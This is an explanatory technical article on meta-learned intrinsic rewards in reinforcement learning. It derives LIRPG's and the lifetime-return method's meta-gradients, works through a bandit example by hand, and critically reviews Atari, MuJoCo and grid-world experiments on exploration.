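The extrinsic rewards disappear in the second line because the environment has already given them, so changing $\eta$ doesn't alter them. The old parameters $\theta$ disappear because the algorithm treats them as constants, although earlier values of $\eta$ affected them through earlier updates. *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem* (Zhang, Stadie and Ba, 2020) writes out the full gradient and shows that LIRPG keeps only the term for the most recent update.

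Finally, the reward parameters take a step of size $\beta$ along the product, $\eta' = \eta + \beta \nabla_\eta J^{\text{ex}}$. In effect, this step raises the intrinsic reward at a given moment if the agent should take the preceding actions more often to earn more extrinsic reward, and lowers it if the agent should take them less often.

**One episode for both steps.** There is a practical snag in $\nabla_{\theta'} J^{\text{ex}}$. It concerns the updated policy, but the episode came from the old one. Playing a second episode with the new policy would double the amount of experience needed. LIRPG uses the first episode again and corrects for the mismatch by importance sampling, which gives each action a weight according to how much more or less likely the new policy is to choose it:

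$$\nabla_{\theta'} J^{\text{ex}} \approx G^{\text{ex}}_t \, \frac{\nabla_{\theta'} \pi_{\theta'}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)} = G^{\text{ex}}_t \, \frac{\pi_{\theta'}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)} \, \nabla_{\theta'} \log \pi_{\theta'}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.5 and the new one would choose it with probability 0.6, the action gets a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. This ratio corrects only for the choice made at that step, not for the different states the new policy would go on to visit. It therefore works best when the two policies are close, as they normally are after one small update.

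Xu and colleagues objected to using the same episode both to update the policy and to evaluate that update. In a game with random rewards, a lucky episode shifts the policy towards whatever the agent happened to do, and evaluating the change on the same episode then makes it look like an improvement.

### A two-armed bandit by hand

A slot machine with two arms is simple enough to work through on paper. The good arm always pays 1 and the bad arm always pays 0. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and picks the good arm with probability $p = \sigma(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so at $\theta = 0$ it picks each arm half the time. The reward function has two parameters, the intrinsic rewards $\eta_g$ for the good arm and $\eta_b$ for the bad arm, and both start at 0. In this example, the agent trains only on the intrinsic reward, to isolate its influence. Both step sizes are 1, and exact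 averages replace random samples.

The expected intrinsic reward is $p\,\eta_g + (1-p)\,\eta_b$, so the policy step is

$$\theta' = \theta + p(1-p)(\eta_g - \eta_b) = 0 + 0.25 \times 0 = 0$$

The policy stays where it is, because nothing yet distinguishes the arms. The reward step can still make progress. The expected extrinsic reward is just the probability of the good arm, and its slope at $\theta' = 0$ is 0.25. From the policy step, raising $\eta_g$ by a small amount would have raised $\theta'$ by 0.25 times that amount, and raising $\eta_b$ would have lowered it by as much. The meta-gradient is therefore

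$$\frac{\partial J^{\text{ex}}}{\partial \eta_g} = 0.25 \times 0.25 = +0.0625, \qquad \frac{\partial J^{\text{ex}}}{\partial \eta_b} = 0.25 \times (-0.25) = -0.0625$$

After a step of size 1, the intrinsic rewards are 0.0625 and −0.0625, a gap of 0.125. The next policy step moves $\theta$ to $0.25 \times 0.125 = 0.03125$, which raises the probability of the good arm from 0.5 to about 0.508. An agent that learned directly from the extrinsic reward would have reached 0.622 after the same two policy steps. If both agents continue, the figures are:

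| Policy steps taken | Gap between intrinsic rewards | Good arm, intrinsic reward only | Good arm, extrinsic reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| 2 | 0.125 | 50.8% | 62.2% |
| 5 | 0.498 | 57.7% | 76.0% |
| 10 | 1.020 | 77.3% | 87.1% |

The learned reward starts slowly, but by the tenth step the gap between the two intrinsic rewards is larger than the true gap of 1, so the intrinsic reward moves the policy further per step than the extrinsic reward would from the same position. Learning an intrinsic reward has no advantage in a problem this easy, since the extrinsic reward already moves the policy toward the better arm at every step. A learned reward can make up for its slow start only where the extrinsic reward is a poor training signal, for example because it arrives late.

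The meta-gradient in this example shrinks as the policy becomes more certain, because both factors of 0.25 are values of $p(1-p)$. If the agent picks the bad arm 95% of the time, each factor is 0.0475 and the meta-gradient is about 0.0023, 28 times smaller than before. The ordinary policy gradient would shrink only about fivefold. It is therefore especially hard to correct the reward of an agent that has already settled on the wrong behaviour.

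### Fifteen games and five robots

Zheng and colleagues added LIRPG to A2C (advantage actor-critic), a policy-gradient method widely used at the time, and compared it with A2C alone on 15 Atari games. They chose games where A2C played well but learned slowly enough to leave room for improvement. They trained each agent five times per game, for 50 million steps each time. The agent with the learned reward did better on all 15 games, and on 9 of them by more than 10% relative to human scores. The gains ranged from 2% on Double Dunk to 189% on Up'n Down, with a median of 14%.

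An intrinsic reward might help for a trivial reason, such as encouraging the agent to stay alive, so Zheng and colleagues also tested a small constant bonus for every step survived. LIRPG beat this bonus on 13 games and lost to it on Space Invaders and Asterix. The conference version of the paper added a comparison with a bonus for rarely seen screens, which LIRPG matched or beat on every game. The researchers also froze some trained agents and recorded their intrinsic rewards over 100,000 steps. The reward for most actions varied considerably from moment to moment, so the network had learned more than to favor certain actions by a fixed amount.

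The second set of experiments used five simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. The robots normally receive a reward at every step. To make learning harder, the researchers instead gave the accumulated reward every 10, 20 or 40 steps. The learning method was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far each update can change the policy. With a delay of 20 steps, LIRPG did better than PPO for four robots and worse for Ant, averaged over ten runs.

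In a further test, the researchers trained the policy on the intrinsic reward alone, as in the bandit, and used the extrinsic reward only to train the reward network. The robots still learned to move. The intrinsic reward alone did about as well as the mixture of both rewards on three robots, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. This is the best evidence in the paper that a learned reward can hold what an agent needs to know about a task, since a bonus for staying alive would never teach a robot to walk forwards. The comparison with the mixture is weaker evidence, because in the MuJoCo runs the researchers multiplied the extrinsic reward by 0.01 and left the intrinsic one at full strength, so the policy may have lost little when they removed the extrinsic part.

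### How fair was the comparison?

The Atari result is weaker than it sounds. For each game, Zheng and colleagues tried six values of $\lambda$ and four values of $\xi$, a setting that balances two parts of the reward network's training. They plotted the best results but left the A2C baseline at its default settings. Even if all 24 possible combinations were equally good, the best would score about two standard errors above the average by luck. Luck could easily explain the gains of 2% to 5% on five of the games, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the gain of 189%.

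The baseline might also have improved with tuning. It used a discount of 0.99, and Xu and colleagues got their large gain by raising the discount from that value to 0.995 by hand. They used a different agent, so the gain might not carry over to A2C, but it shows how much one default setting can matter on these games.

The robot experiments are fairer in this respect. The researchers used the same LIRPG settings for all five robots but tuned the baseline, a survival bonus, separately for each one. LIRPG still beat the bonus on four robots and matched it on HalfCheetah.

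The weakness of that evidence is the choice of task. Zhang and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, ran the original LIRPG code on robots with their normal, undelayed rewards. They found that it didn't improve final performance over PPO and was sometimes unstable. They allowed that LIRPG might work best when rewards are sparse, but doubted that the delayed tasks represent sparse rewards properly. The delayed tasks still give a lump sum on a regular schedule, every 20 steps, whereas in a truly sparse task the agent gets nothing until it has made real progress. The results show that a reward trained by gradient can help an agent within a single run when the task's own reward arrives late, but not that it helps in general.

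### One task, one lifetime

LIRPG starts the policy and the reward function from random values and trains them together in a single run on one task. Zheng and colleagues presented this as a challenge they had taken on, because the reward has to become useful quickly enough to help the agent that is still learning it. But the reward never has to help any other agent. They did not train a new agent with a finished reward function, and there is little reason to expect that this would work well. By the end of training, the reward function has adapted to a policy that already plays competently, and an untrained policy may need quite different rewards.

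The objective $J^{\text{ex}}$ also covers too short a period for the room with the red and blue boxes. It measures one episode, played just after one update, so a −1 from the red box counts purely as a loss. The reward network also has no record of earlier episodes, because its output depends on the current state and action. Until further updates change $\eta$, opening the blue box earns the same intrinsic reward whether or not the red box has already given −1.

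To learn a reward that helps new agents, the outer loop has to train many agents from scratch and judge the reward by how well they perform over their whole lifetimes. Dabney and Barto did this with tables in 2010, and Zheng and colleagues did it with neural networks in 2020.

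## How is a reward function trained to serve an agent's whole lifetime?

Zheng and colleagues (2020) applied LIRPG's central idea, differentiating through the policy update, to a long succession of agents. Each lifetime starts with a new task and an agent with random policy parameters. In the inner loop, the agent plays and updates its policy a few times, using only the intrinsic reward. The outer loop then adjusts the reward parameters $\eta$ in the direction that would have earned the agent more extrinsic reward over the rest of its lifetime. The two loops alternate until the lifetime ends, and only $\eta$ passes to the next agent. To test the finished reward function, the researchers trained new agents on it and measured the extrinsic reward those agents earned.

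Here the agent always trains on the intrinsic reward alone, which was only a side test in the 2018 robot experiments. The agent still depends on the designer's extrinsic reward, because the reward network's input includes the extrinsic rewards received so far.

### The objective and its gradient

The objective is the expected lifetime return:

$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0 \sim \Theta,\; \mathcal{T} \sim p(\mathcal{T})} \Big[ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\eta(\tau \mid \theta_0)} \big[ G^{\text{life}} \big] \Big]$$

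Here $\Theta$ is the distribution of starting policies, $p(\mathcal{T})$ is the task distribution, and $\tau$ is the complete history of a lifetime. This is the optimal reward problem with lifetime return as the fitness function and the agent's random starting policy made explicit. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024) describes this kind of objective as a common setting in meta-reinforcement learning.

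The probability of a history shows where the reward function comes in:

$$p_\eta(\tau \mid \theta_0) = p(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_{\theta_t}(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(d_{t+1}, r_{t+1}, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad \theta_t = f(\theta_{t-1}, \eta)$$

Here $d$ indicates whether an episode has just ended, and $f$ is the policy update. Given the state and action, the environment's responses don't depend on $\eta$, so the reward function can change a lifetime only through $\theta_t$, the agent's policy parameters at step $t$.

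To derive the gradient, Zheng and colleagues treat the learning agent as one large policy. Its next action depends on $\theta_t$, and $\theta_t$ depends on the starting parameters, the history and $\eta$. So one can write the agent as a policy $\pi_\eta(a_t \mid \tau_t)$ with parameters $\eta$ that responds to the whole history. The ordinary policy gradient applies to any such policy, and the chain rule then gives

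$$\nabla_\eta J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ G^{\text{life}}_t \; \nabla_{\theta_t} \log \pi_{\theta_t}(a_t \mid s_t) \; \nabla_\eta \theta_t \Big]$$

- $G^{\text{life}}_t$ is the extrinsic return from step $t$ to the end of the lifetime.
- $\nabla_{\theta_t} \log \pi_{\theta_t}(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction that makes the action just taken more probable, as in the ordinary policy gradient.
- $\nabla_\eta \theta_t$ measures how different the policy parameters would now be if the reward function had been slightly different from the start of the lifetime.

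If a high lifetime return follows an action, the update moves the reward parameters $\eta$ towards rewards that would have made the agent more likely to take that action.

LIRPG computes $\nabla_\eta \theta_t$ for a single policy update. Over several updates the effects accumulate. If $g_k$ is the policy gradient at update $k$, so that $\theta_k = \theta_{k-1} + \alpha\, g_k(\theta_{k-1}, \eta)$, then

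$$\nabla_\eta \theta_k = \nabla_\eta \theta_{k-1} + \alpha \left[ \frac{\partial g_k}{\partial \eta} + \frac{\partial g_k}{\partial \theta_{k-1}} \nabla_\eta \theta_{k-1} \right]$$

The term $\partial g_k / \partial \eta$ is the direct effect of the reward function on this update. The last term accounts for how earlier changes in the policy alter this update. In principle the recursion runs back to the agent's first update, but a lifetime can contain thousands of updates, and differentiating through all of them is impractical. Zheng and colleagues cut the recursion off after $N = 5$ updates.

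### A reward function with a memory

In place of LIRPG's reward network, which keeps no record of earlier episodes, the 2020 method uses a recurrent network whose input is the whole history of the lifetime:

$$\tau_t = (s_0, a_0, r_1, d_1, s_1, \dots, r_t, d_t, s_t)$$

The reward network is small, with a convolutional layer of 16 filters that processes the grid, a layer of 64 units, and an LSTM. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network that carries a set of numbers (here 64) from step to step and learns what to keep in them. These numbers persist when an episode ends. An arctangent function on the output keeps each intrinsic reward between about −1.57 and 1.57. The policy network has similar layers but no LSTM.

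The reward network thus stores what it learns in two places. Its weights $\eta$ hold what is true in every lifetime, for example that one of the two boxes is good and the other bad. Its recurrent state holds what has happened in this lifetime, for example that red gave −1. Together they give the network enough information to favour blue from the next episode on.

The 2020 method also replaces LIRPG's episodic objective with the lifetime return, because a memory is no use if the outer loop trains the reward to discourage exploration.

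### Estimating the rest of a lifetime

The lifetime return creates a practical problem. The algorithm updates $\eta$ after every five policy updates, when most of the lifetime still lies ahead and nobody knows what it will bring. Zheng and colleagues fill the gap with a lifetime value function $V_\phi(\tau_t)$, a second recurrent network with the same inputs as the reward network. It estimates the extrinsic reward still to come, across all remaining episodes. The algorithm adds this estimate to the $n$ rewards it has actually observed:

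$$G^{\text{life},\phi}_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n} + \gamma^n V_\phi(\tau_{t+n})$$

The same quantity serves as a target for training the value function:

$$\phi' = \phi + \alpha' \big( G^{\text{life},\phi}_t - V_\phi(\tau_t) \big) \nabla_\phi V_\phi(\tau_t)$$

The estimate $V_\phi$ has to depend on the history, because an agent at the starting cell has better prospects if it already knows where the goal is. This dependence also lets exploration get credit before it leads to reward. When the agent opens the red box, it receives −1, but the history now contains the information that blue is good, so a well-trained $V_\phi$ rises. The parameters $\phi$ persist between lifetimes during training, but agents never learn from $V_\phi$, and a finished reward function works without it.

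The agent already has a value function, but it estimates intrinsic reward only up to the end of the episode, with a discount of 0.9. In *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022) tested the effect of using the wrong value function in the outer loop. Their agents learned a discount factor, much as Xu and colleagues' did, and the inner and outer value functions differed only in their discounts. In a toy problem that required looking far ahead, agents that used the inner value function in the outer loop started with a discount of 0.95, failed to raise it and settled on a short-sighted policy. Agents with a separate value function for the outer discount solved the problem. Both versions used exact values, so estimation error can't explain the failure. In the game Snake, the separate function only sped up learning,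 and both versions eventually reached the maximum return. The mismatch is larger when the agent learns a reward, because the two value functions would then differ in their rewards as well as their discounts.

### One outer update, step by step

One of the test environments, Random ABC, is a 5×5 room with three objects whose values change from lifetime to lifetime. Reaching any object ends the episode. The agent updates its policy after every four steps, and a single update of the reward function goes like this:

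1. The agent has policy parameters $\theta_0$, which the algorithm treats as fixed. It plays four steps, the reward network assigns each step an intrinsic reward, and the agent updates its policy to $\theta_1$.
2. With $\theta_1$ the agent plays four more steps. The extrinsic rewards from this batch help to show how good $\theta_1$ is, while the intrinsic rewards from the same batch produce $\theta_2$.
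3. The agent continues in this way until the fifth update produces $\theta_5$.
4. With $\theta_5$ it plays a sixth batch, which serves only to evaluate $\theta_5$.
5. For every step in batches two to six, the algorithm adds up the extrinsic rewards from there to the end of the sixth batch, adds the discounted lifetime value at that point, and subtracts the lifetime value estimated for the step itself. The result is positive if things went better than expected.
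6. The algorithm differentiates back through the five updates and changes $\eta$. It also updates $\phi$, and the agent carries on from $\theta_5$ with the new reward function.

An intrinsic reward in the first batch can influence all five updated policies, so extrinsic rewards from the next five batches contribute to its gradient. An intrinsic reward in the fifth batch influences only $\theta_5$, so only extrinsic rewards from the sixth batch contribute. The actions in the first batch contribute nothing to the gradient, because $\theta_0$ counts as a constant.

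Each updated policy is evaluated on a batch that it wasn't trained on. This addresses Xu and colleagues' objection that LIRPG used the same episode both to update the policy and to evaluate the update. It also removes the need for importance sampling, because the policy being evaluated is the one that generated the actions in the batch.

Besides reward, the learning rules in both loops include a small entropy term, which favours policies that spread their probability over several actions. This keeps an agent from settling too early on one action and rarely trying the others.

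### The scale of training

Zheng and colleagues ran 64 lifetimes in parallel, each with its own task and random policy, and averaged their meta-gradients before each update to $\eta$. They updated $\eta$ 200,000 times in each environment. Besides Empty Rooms and Random ABC, they used Non-stationary ABC, where two objects swap values during the lifetime, and Key-Box, where the agent needs a key before it can open a box.

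The episode and batch figures below are published settings. The other columns are calculated from them, assuming that every episode runs to its time limit and that each reward update advances a lifetime by five batches.

| Environment | Episodes per lifetime | Steps per batch | Steps per lifetime | Policy updates per lifetime | Lifetimes used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ABC | 50 | 4 | 500 | 125 | 512,000 |
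| Empty Rooms | 200 | 8 | 20,000 | 2,500 | 25,600 |
| Non-stationary ABC | 1,000 | 4 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 25,600 |
| Key-Box | 5,000 | 16 | 500,000 | 31,250 | 2,048 |

Episodes that end early make lifetimes shorter and more numerous. On the same assumptions, training took between 256 million and just over a billion steps, though a person could solve any of these grid worlds in minutes. The table also shows that the truncated gradient in Key-Box covers only five policy updates, or 1/6,250 of a full-length lifetime. The value function estimates the reward after those updates, but the gradient still misses the reward function's influence through later updates, which is a separate source of bias.

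Researchers now use a similar arrangement to learn complete update rules. In *GREMLIN* (2026), 32 agents train in parallel, and a new agent replaces each one after a lifetime of 100,000 to 1 million steps. *GREMLIN* follows the procedure of DiscoRL, a larger project that used lifetimes of 20 million to 200 million steps.

### How much of a lifetime does the return count?

The gradient derivation assumes no discounting, but the experiments used an outer discount of 0.99 per step. At that discount, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, and one 500 steps away has a weight below 0.01. If rewards arrived at a steady rate in a long lifetime, the next 100 steps would account for 63% of the discounted total.

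Taken literally, the objective $J(\eta)$ would then ignore nearly all rewards after the first 500 steps of a lifetime, which in Key-Box could be as few as five episodes out of 5,000. In practice, the algorithm calculates a return from each step, so rewards late in a lifetime also help to train $\eta$. But each action gets credit mainly for rewards in the next hundred steps or so.

The room with the token and the two boxes shows when this matters. Suppose the agent either takes the token in all ten episodes or opens a random box first and keeps to the good one afterwards. With the first episode's reward at full weight, the average returns are:

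| Steps per episode | Token every time | Open a box, then keep to the good one |
|---|---|---|
| Any number, no discount | 2.00 | 9.00 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 7.06 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

With episodes of 200 steps, exploring no longer improves the discounted objective, although it would still earn more than four times as much undiscounted reward. Random ABC's episodes are short enough to avoid this problem. No object is more than eight moves away, so an agent that goes straight to one completes at least a dozen episodes in 100 steps. In Empty Rooms, an episode lasts 100 steps whenever the agent fails to find the goal, so the objective gives much less weight to the later rewards that a long search makes possible.

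A designer can keep an episode's length from reducing how much the next episode counts by discounting episodes separately from steps. *MAGE* (2026), a training method for language agents, uses one discount within an episode and another across episodes.

A long horizon may also be less necessary for exploration than the argument suggests. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), meta-trained agents kept exploring, with no appreciable loss of performance, even when the researchers set the discount across episodes to zero. So exploration by itself is poor evidence that the lifetime objective caused it. Zheng and colleagues have more direct evidence. They trained reward functions on the lifetime return and on the episodic return, and the lifetime ones did better in three of the four environments.

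### A changing reward for an agent without memory

A reward that depends on history is harder to learn from. In an ordinary task, the reward for an action in a given state doesn't change over time, so old experience stays valid. Here, opening the red box may earn a positive intrinsic reward in the first episode and a negative one in the second, even from the same cell with the same move. The agent's policy receives only the current state, which doesn't explain the change. The problem is therefore non-stationary for the agent, and its value estimates go out of date whenever the reward network changes its response.

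Hand-made exploration bonuses also depend on information missing from the state. For example, a bonus for rarely visited places shrinks with every visit, but the state contains no visit count. In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, Creus Castanyer and Romoff (2023) describe such bonuses as difficult to optimise. They give the agent the missing statistics as an extra input, which makes the reward a fixed function of what the agent can see. This improved several kinds of bonus, including in tasks with sparse rewards.

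Zheng and colleagues do not give the policy this information, so anything the reward network stores can reach the agent only through changes in the intrinsic reward. The outer loop also provides some protection, which a hand-made bonus lacks, against rewards that change too quickly for agents to follow. Such rewards score badly because the outer loop evaluates the reward function on agents that have to learn from it as it changes.

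The policy can still act as if it remembered earlier episodes because its parameters change. Suppose two agents start with the same parameters, but one finds that red is bad and the other finds that it is good. They then learn from different intrinsic rewards and end up with different $\theta$. A few episodes later, when both are in the same cell and see the same thing, the first tends to go to blue and the second to red. Beck and colleagues note that, in general, a learning procedure and the policy it produces can together be viewed as a single policy that depends on history. The derivation of the meta-gradient relied on the same view.

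Beck and colleagues add that, when every episode counts, the best such policy explores only as far as the information is likely to raise later returns. The reward network could in principle keep a probability for each possible task in its recurrent state, but the policy would change more slowly than those probabilities. Suppose an agent has one adjustable preference for each of red, blue and the token, and starts with a one-third probability of choosing each. If it opens blue and receives the largest possible intrinsic reward, 1.57, one update with a step size of 0.1 raises the probability of blue from 33.3% to only 36.9%. In the grid worlds, the network can also reward each step on the way to an object, which gives it several chances per episode to change the policy.

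## What did the learned rewards know about exploring and exploiting?

Zheng and colleagues designed each of their four grid worlds so that some facts hold in every lifetime and each agent has to discover others for itself. The reward network can store the shared facts in its weights and what the current agent has discovered in its recurrent state.

| Environment | Constant | Variable | What a useful reward has to encourage |
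|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Layout, starting cell, exactly one goal | The goal's cell, by lifetime | Searching new cells, then going straight back to the goal |
| Random ABC | The range of each object's value: A from −1 to 1, B from −0.5 to 0, C from 0 to 0.5 | The exact values, by lifetime | Trying A and C but not B, then keeping to the better one |
| Key-Box | The same ranges for three boxes, and a key that opens them | The values, by lifetime; all positions, by episode | Fetching the key, then the same as in Random ABC |
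| Non-stationary ABC | B is worth −0.5; one of A and C is worth 1 and the other −1; they swap every 250 episodes | Which of the two is good at the moment | Switching quickly after each swap |

After training a reward function in each environment, the researchers gave it to new agents and averaged the results over 30 seeds. They compared these agents with four others that had no learned reward:

- an agent that learned from the extrinsic reward and maximised the return of each episode;
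- an agent that learned from the extrinsic reward but maximised the lifetime return, so that an action also got credit for rewards in later episodes;
- an agent with a count-based bonus, which pays less for a place the more often the agent has been there;
- an agent with a curiosity bonus called ICM (intrinsic curiosity module), which pays for events that a network fails to predict, using features that reflect what the agent's own actions can change.

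None of the four methods carries anything from one lifetime to the next. If the learned reward beats them, it must have passed on something useful from earlier lifetimes. This comparison can't show that a reward carries that knowledge better than a policy would, so Zheng and colleagues also ran two methods that carry over a policy.

### Looking for one hidden goal

In Empty Rooms, new agents learned faster with the learned reward than with either kind of extrinsic reward or with the count-based bonus. Maps of the first 3,000 steps (at least 30 episodes) show why. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit cells it hadn't visited until it found the goal, and then to go back there and stop searching.

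The two hand-made bonuses encouraged exploration, but they kept doing so after the agent had found the goal, which interfered with collecting the reward. A visit count contains no information about how many goals there are. Every training lifetime had exactly one goal, so the outer loop could improve the learned reward by removing the bonus for new cells as soon as the history contained a success.

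Zheng and colleagues conclude that curiosity can emerge from the objective when many different states might turn out to be rewarding. This claim goes further than the worm experiment in the three corridors, where the researchers supplied a novelty term and the search only chose its weight. Zheng and colleagues supplied no such term, so the network had to construct something like a visit record from the raw history. The outer loop scored the network only on how often agents reached the goal.

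The test was undemanding in that it included no new goal positions. Training covered roughly 25,600 lifetimes, far more than the grid has cells, so every possible position must have come up many times. The reward function still had no advance information about where the goal was in a new lifetime.

### Three objects of uncertain value

Exploring in Random ABC can mean giving up reward, unlike in Empty Rooms, where an agent that hasn't found the goal gives up none by searching. An agent that visits A could have gone to C instead, where the reward is never below 0 and averages 0.25. The reward at A averages 0, so the agent gives up 0.25 in expectation the first time it visits A.

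The visit can pay off because the agent may keep whichever object turns out better. Suppose C is worth $c$. With probability $(1+c)/2$, A is worth less than that and the agent keeps $c$. Otherwise it keeps A. Its average reward per episode from then on is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(A,c)] = c\cdot\frac{1+c}{2} + \int_c^1 \frac{a}{2}\,da = \frac{(1+c)^2}{4}$$

Averaging over the possible values of C, from 0 to 0.5, gives

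$$\mathbb{E}[\max(A,C)] = 2\int_0^{0.5} \frac{(1+c)^2}{4}\,dc = \frac{1.5^3-1}{6} \approx 0.396$$

Over a lifetime of 50 episodes, without discounting, the average totals are:

| Behaviour | While trying objects | Afterwards | Lifetime total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to C every time | none | 50 × 0.25 | 12.50 |
| Try A, then C, keep the better | 0 + 0.25 | 48 × 0.396 | 19.25 |
| Try A, B and C, keep the best | 0 − 0.25 + 0.25 | 47 × 0.396 | 18.60 |

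Giving up 0.25 in the first episode therefore gains the agent about 7 later. An objective that scores each episode separately leaves out this later gain. Under that objective, A is worth an average of 0 and C is worth 0.25, so the meta-gradient lowers the intrinsic rewards that led the agent to A. The lifetime objective includes the later gain, and the second strategy earns about 2.2 more than the first even with the experiment's discount of 0.99 per step, assuming five steps per episode.

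In most lifetimes, though, the visit to A is a waste, because A is better than C only 37.5% of the time. When A is better, it is better by an average of 0.39 per episode, which is enough to make up for the wasted visits in the other lifetimes. An outer loop can discover this fact about the task distribution by averaging over many lifetimes, but a single agent can't learn it from its own experience because it only ever sees one value for A.

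The third row shows why the agent should leave B alone. B is never worth more than 0 and C is never worth less, so B can't be the best object. B's exact value is as uncertain as C's, since both ranges are 0.5 wide, but learning it would never change what the agent does next. A bonus for novelty would still send the agent to B.

The learned reward made these distinctions. Zheng and colleagues add up the intrinsic reward along a route to each object in one lifetime, where A is worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1. In the first episode, the route to A has the highest total. In the second, the route to C has the highest total if the agent has been to A, and the route to A does if it has been to C. From the third episode on, the route to A has the highest total in both cases. The route to B earns negative reward throughout. These totals are for given routes. A new agent's own behaviour follows the pattern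 with some delay, because its policy changes in small steps.

The delay was short. The researchers wrote a strategy by hand that goes to A in the first episode, to C in the second and then to the better of the two. It is built on the knowledge that B is bad, and it controls the agent's moves directly. Agents that started from random behaviour and had only the learned reward performed nearly as well. This is a better test than the other baselines because the hand-written strategy also uses the relevant knowledge about the task distribution.

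The hand-written strategy that Zheng and colleagues treat as an upper bound can be improved slightly. If A turns out to be worth more than 0.5, C can't beat it. Skipping C in those cases would add 0.125 per lifetime on average, too little to affect the comparison.

### A key that is worth nothing

Key-Box puts the same three values inside boxes and adds a key. The agent has to pick up the key before it can open any box, and the key gives an extrinsic reward of 0. The agent, key and boxes are placed at random at the start of every episode, which produces more than three billion distinct states. An agent can't visit them all, or learn a fixed route to the key or a box.

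Agents trained on the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box, even though a lifetime can last 5,000 episodes. Agents trained on the learned reward explored near-optimally, according to Zheng and colleagues. They conclude that the reward function captured the causal link between the key and the boxes, which was the same in every training lifetime.

The distribution of box values suggests one reason the extrinsic reward failed. A new agent can't tell the boxes apart, so it opens them more or less at random. In half of all lifetimes, the average value of the three boxes is below zero, so an agent that fetches the key and opens a random box does worse on average than one that never touches the key. That agent would first learn to avoid the key. The learned reward can avoid this problem because it can reinforce fetching the key before the agent has opened any box.

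This resembles the earlier Boxes experiment, where the best reward function rewarded agents for opening a box, although only eating counted towards fitness. The researchers could read that reward directly from a table of numbers. In Key-Box, they infer what the reward function contains from how well agents perform with it. Their pictures of intrinsic rewards cover only the other three environments, so the size and timing of any reward for the key remain unknown.

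### A change that comes on schedule

The first three environments stay the same for a whole lifetime. In Non-stationary ABC, the values of A and C swap after episodes 250, 500 and 750, so an agent that has learned to go to the good object is now going to the worst one, which is worth −1. Agents with the learned reward recovered quickly after a swap, and faster than all the baselines.

The reward function also did something before the swap. A few episodes ahead of it, the intrinsic reward for going to the currently good object turned negative, and the agent's policy became less certain. Zheng and colleagues measured this certainty by the policy's entropy:

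$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

For a choice between two objects, entropy is 0.06 if the agent picks one of them 99% of the time, 0.50 if it picks one 80% of the time, and 0.69 if it picks each half the time.

Less certainty helps because a policy-gradient agent is slow to change a choice it makes almost every time. In the two-armed bandit, the average update was proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one arm. By that rule, an agent that picks the wrong object 99% of the time needs about 17 times as many updates to get back to 50% as one that picks it 80% of the time. Choosing the right object 80% of the time instead of 99% for the last five episodes before a swap loses 1.9 in extrinsic reward, slightly less than the 2 lost by choosing the wrong object in a single episode after the swap.

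Zheng and colleagues describe the agent as motivated not to commit too firmly because it anticipates change. But the swap always came after 250 episodes, in both training and testing. They list starting values of 1 for A and −1 for C in their appendix and mention no variation between lifetimes. If every lifetime started that way, all followed the same timetable, and the reward function only had to reproduce it. The reward network receives no clock signal, so it would have to count episodes in its recurrent state or use some other sign, such as a long run of direct trips to the same object. Either way, the experiment gives no reason to expect the agent to anticipate changes that come at irregular times.

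It also leaves open how much of the quick recovery came from anticipating the swap and how much from reacting quickly after it. *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (Luketina, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence about quick reaction. Its agents chose between two objects worth +1 and −1, whose values swapped every 100,000 steps in a single lifetime of 10 million steps. The meta-gradient adjusted how much the agents explored but did not change the reward. In one version, it tuned the weight on entropy as a single number. In another, it trained a small network that set this weight from the agent's recent rewards, so a sudden drop in reward could immediately increase exploration.

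For a policy-gradient agent, adjusting the single number raised the total return by only 4% over a fixed setting. The network with access to recent rewards raised it by 27%, and by 40% with an improved outer objective. That network's input covered about 160 steps, much too few to predict when the next swap would come, so its advantage must have come from reacting well after swaps. For a Q-learning agent, adjusting a single exploration setting already tripled the return, and the reward history added another 8%. Luketina and colleagues also varied how often the environment changed, and found that meta-gradients without such a history gave no consistent advantage when changes were frequent.

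So a record of recent rewards can make recovery much faster without any foresight. A version of Non-stationary ABC with randomly timed swaps would tell the two explanations apart, because a reward function could still react to a swap but could no longer prepare for one at a particular episode.

### Does the reward need both a memory and a long horizon?

Zheng and colleagues tested the reward network's memory and the lifetime objective by removing each in turn. In one test they replaced the recurrent reward network with one that receives only the current step. In the other they kept the recurrent network but trained it on the episodic return.

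The history was crucial in all four environments. Without it, a finished reward function treats the same step the same way throughout a lifetime. It can penalise B, which is bad in every lifetime, but it can't favour C once the agent has tried A, or stop rewarding new cells once the agent has found the goal. In Random ABC, such a reward can at best pass on each object's value as the agent encounters it and add some fixed preferences.

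The lifetime return helped in Random ABC, Key-Box and Non-stationary ABC but made no clear difference in Empty Rooms, probably because exploring there doesn't mean giving up any other reward. An agent that searches new cells may find the goal in the same episode, so the episodic return is already enough to encourage searching. In the other three environments, an agent may have to accept a low return in one episode to learn something that raises its return only in later ones.

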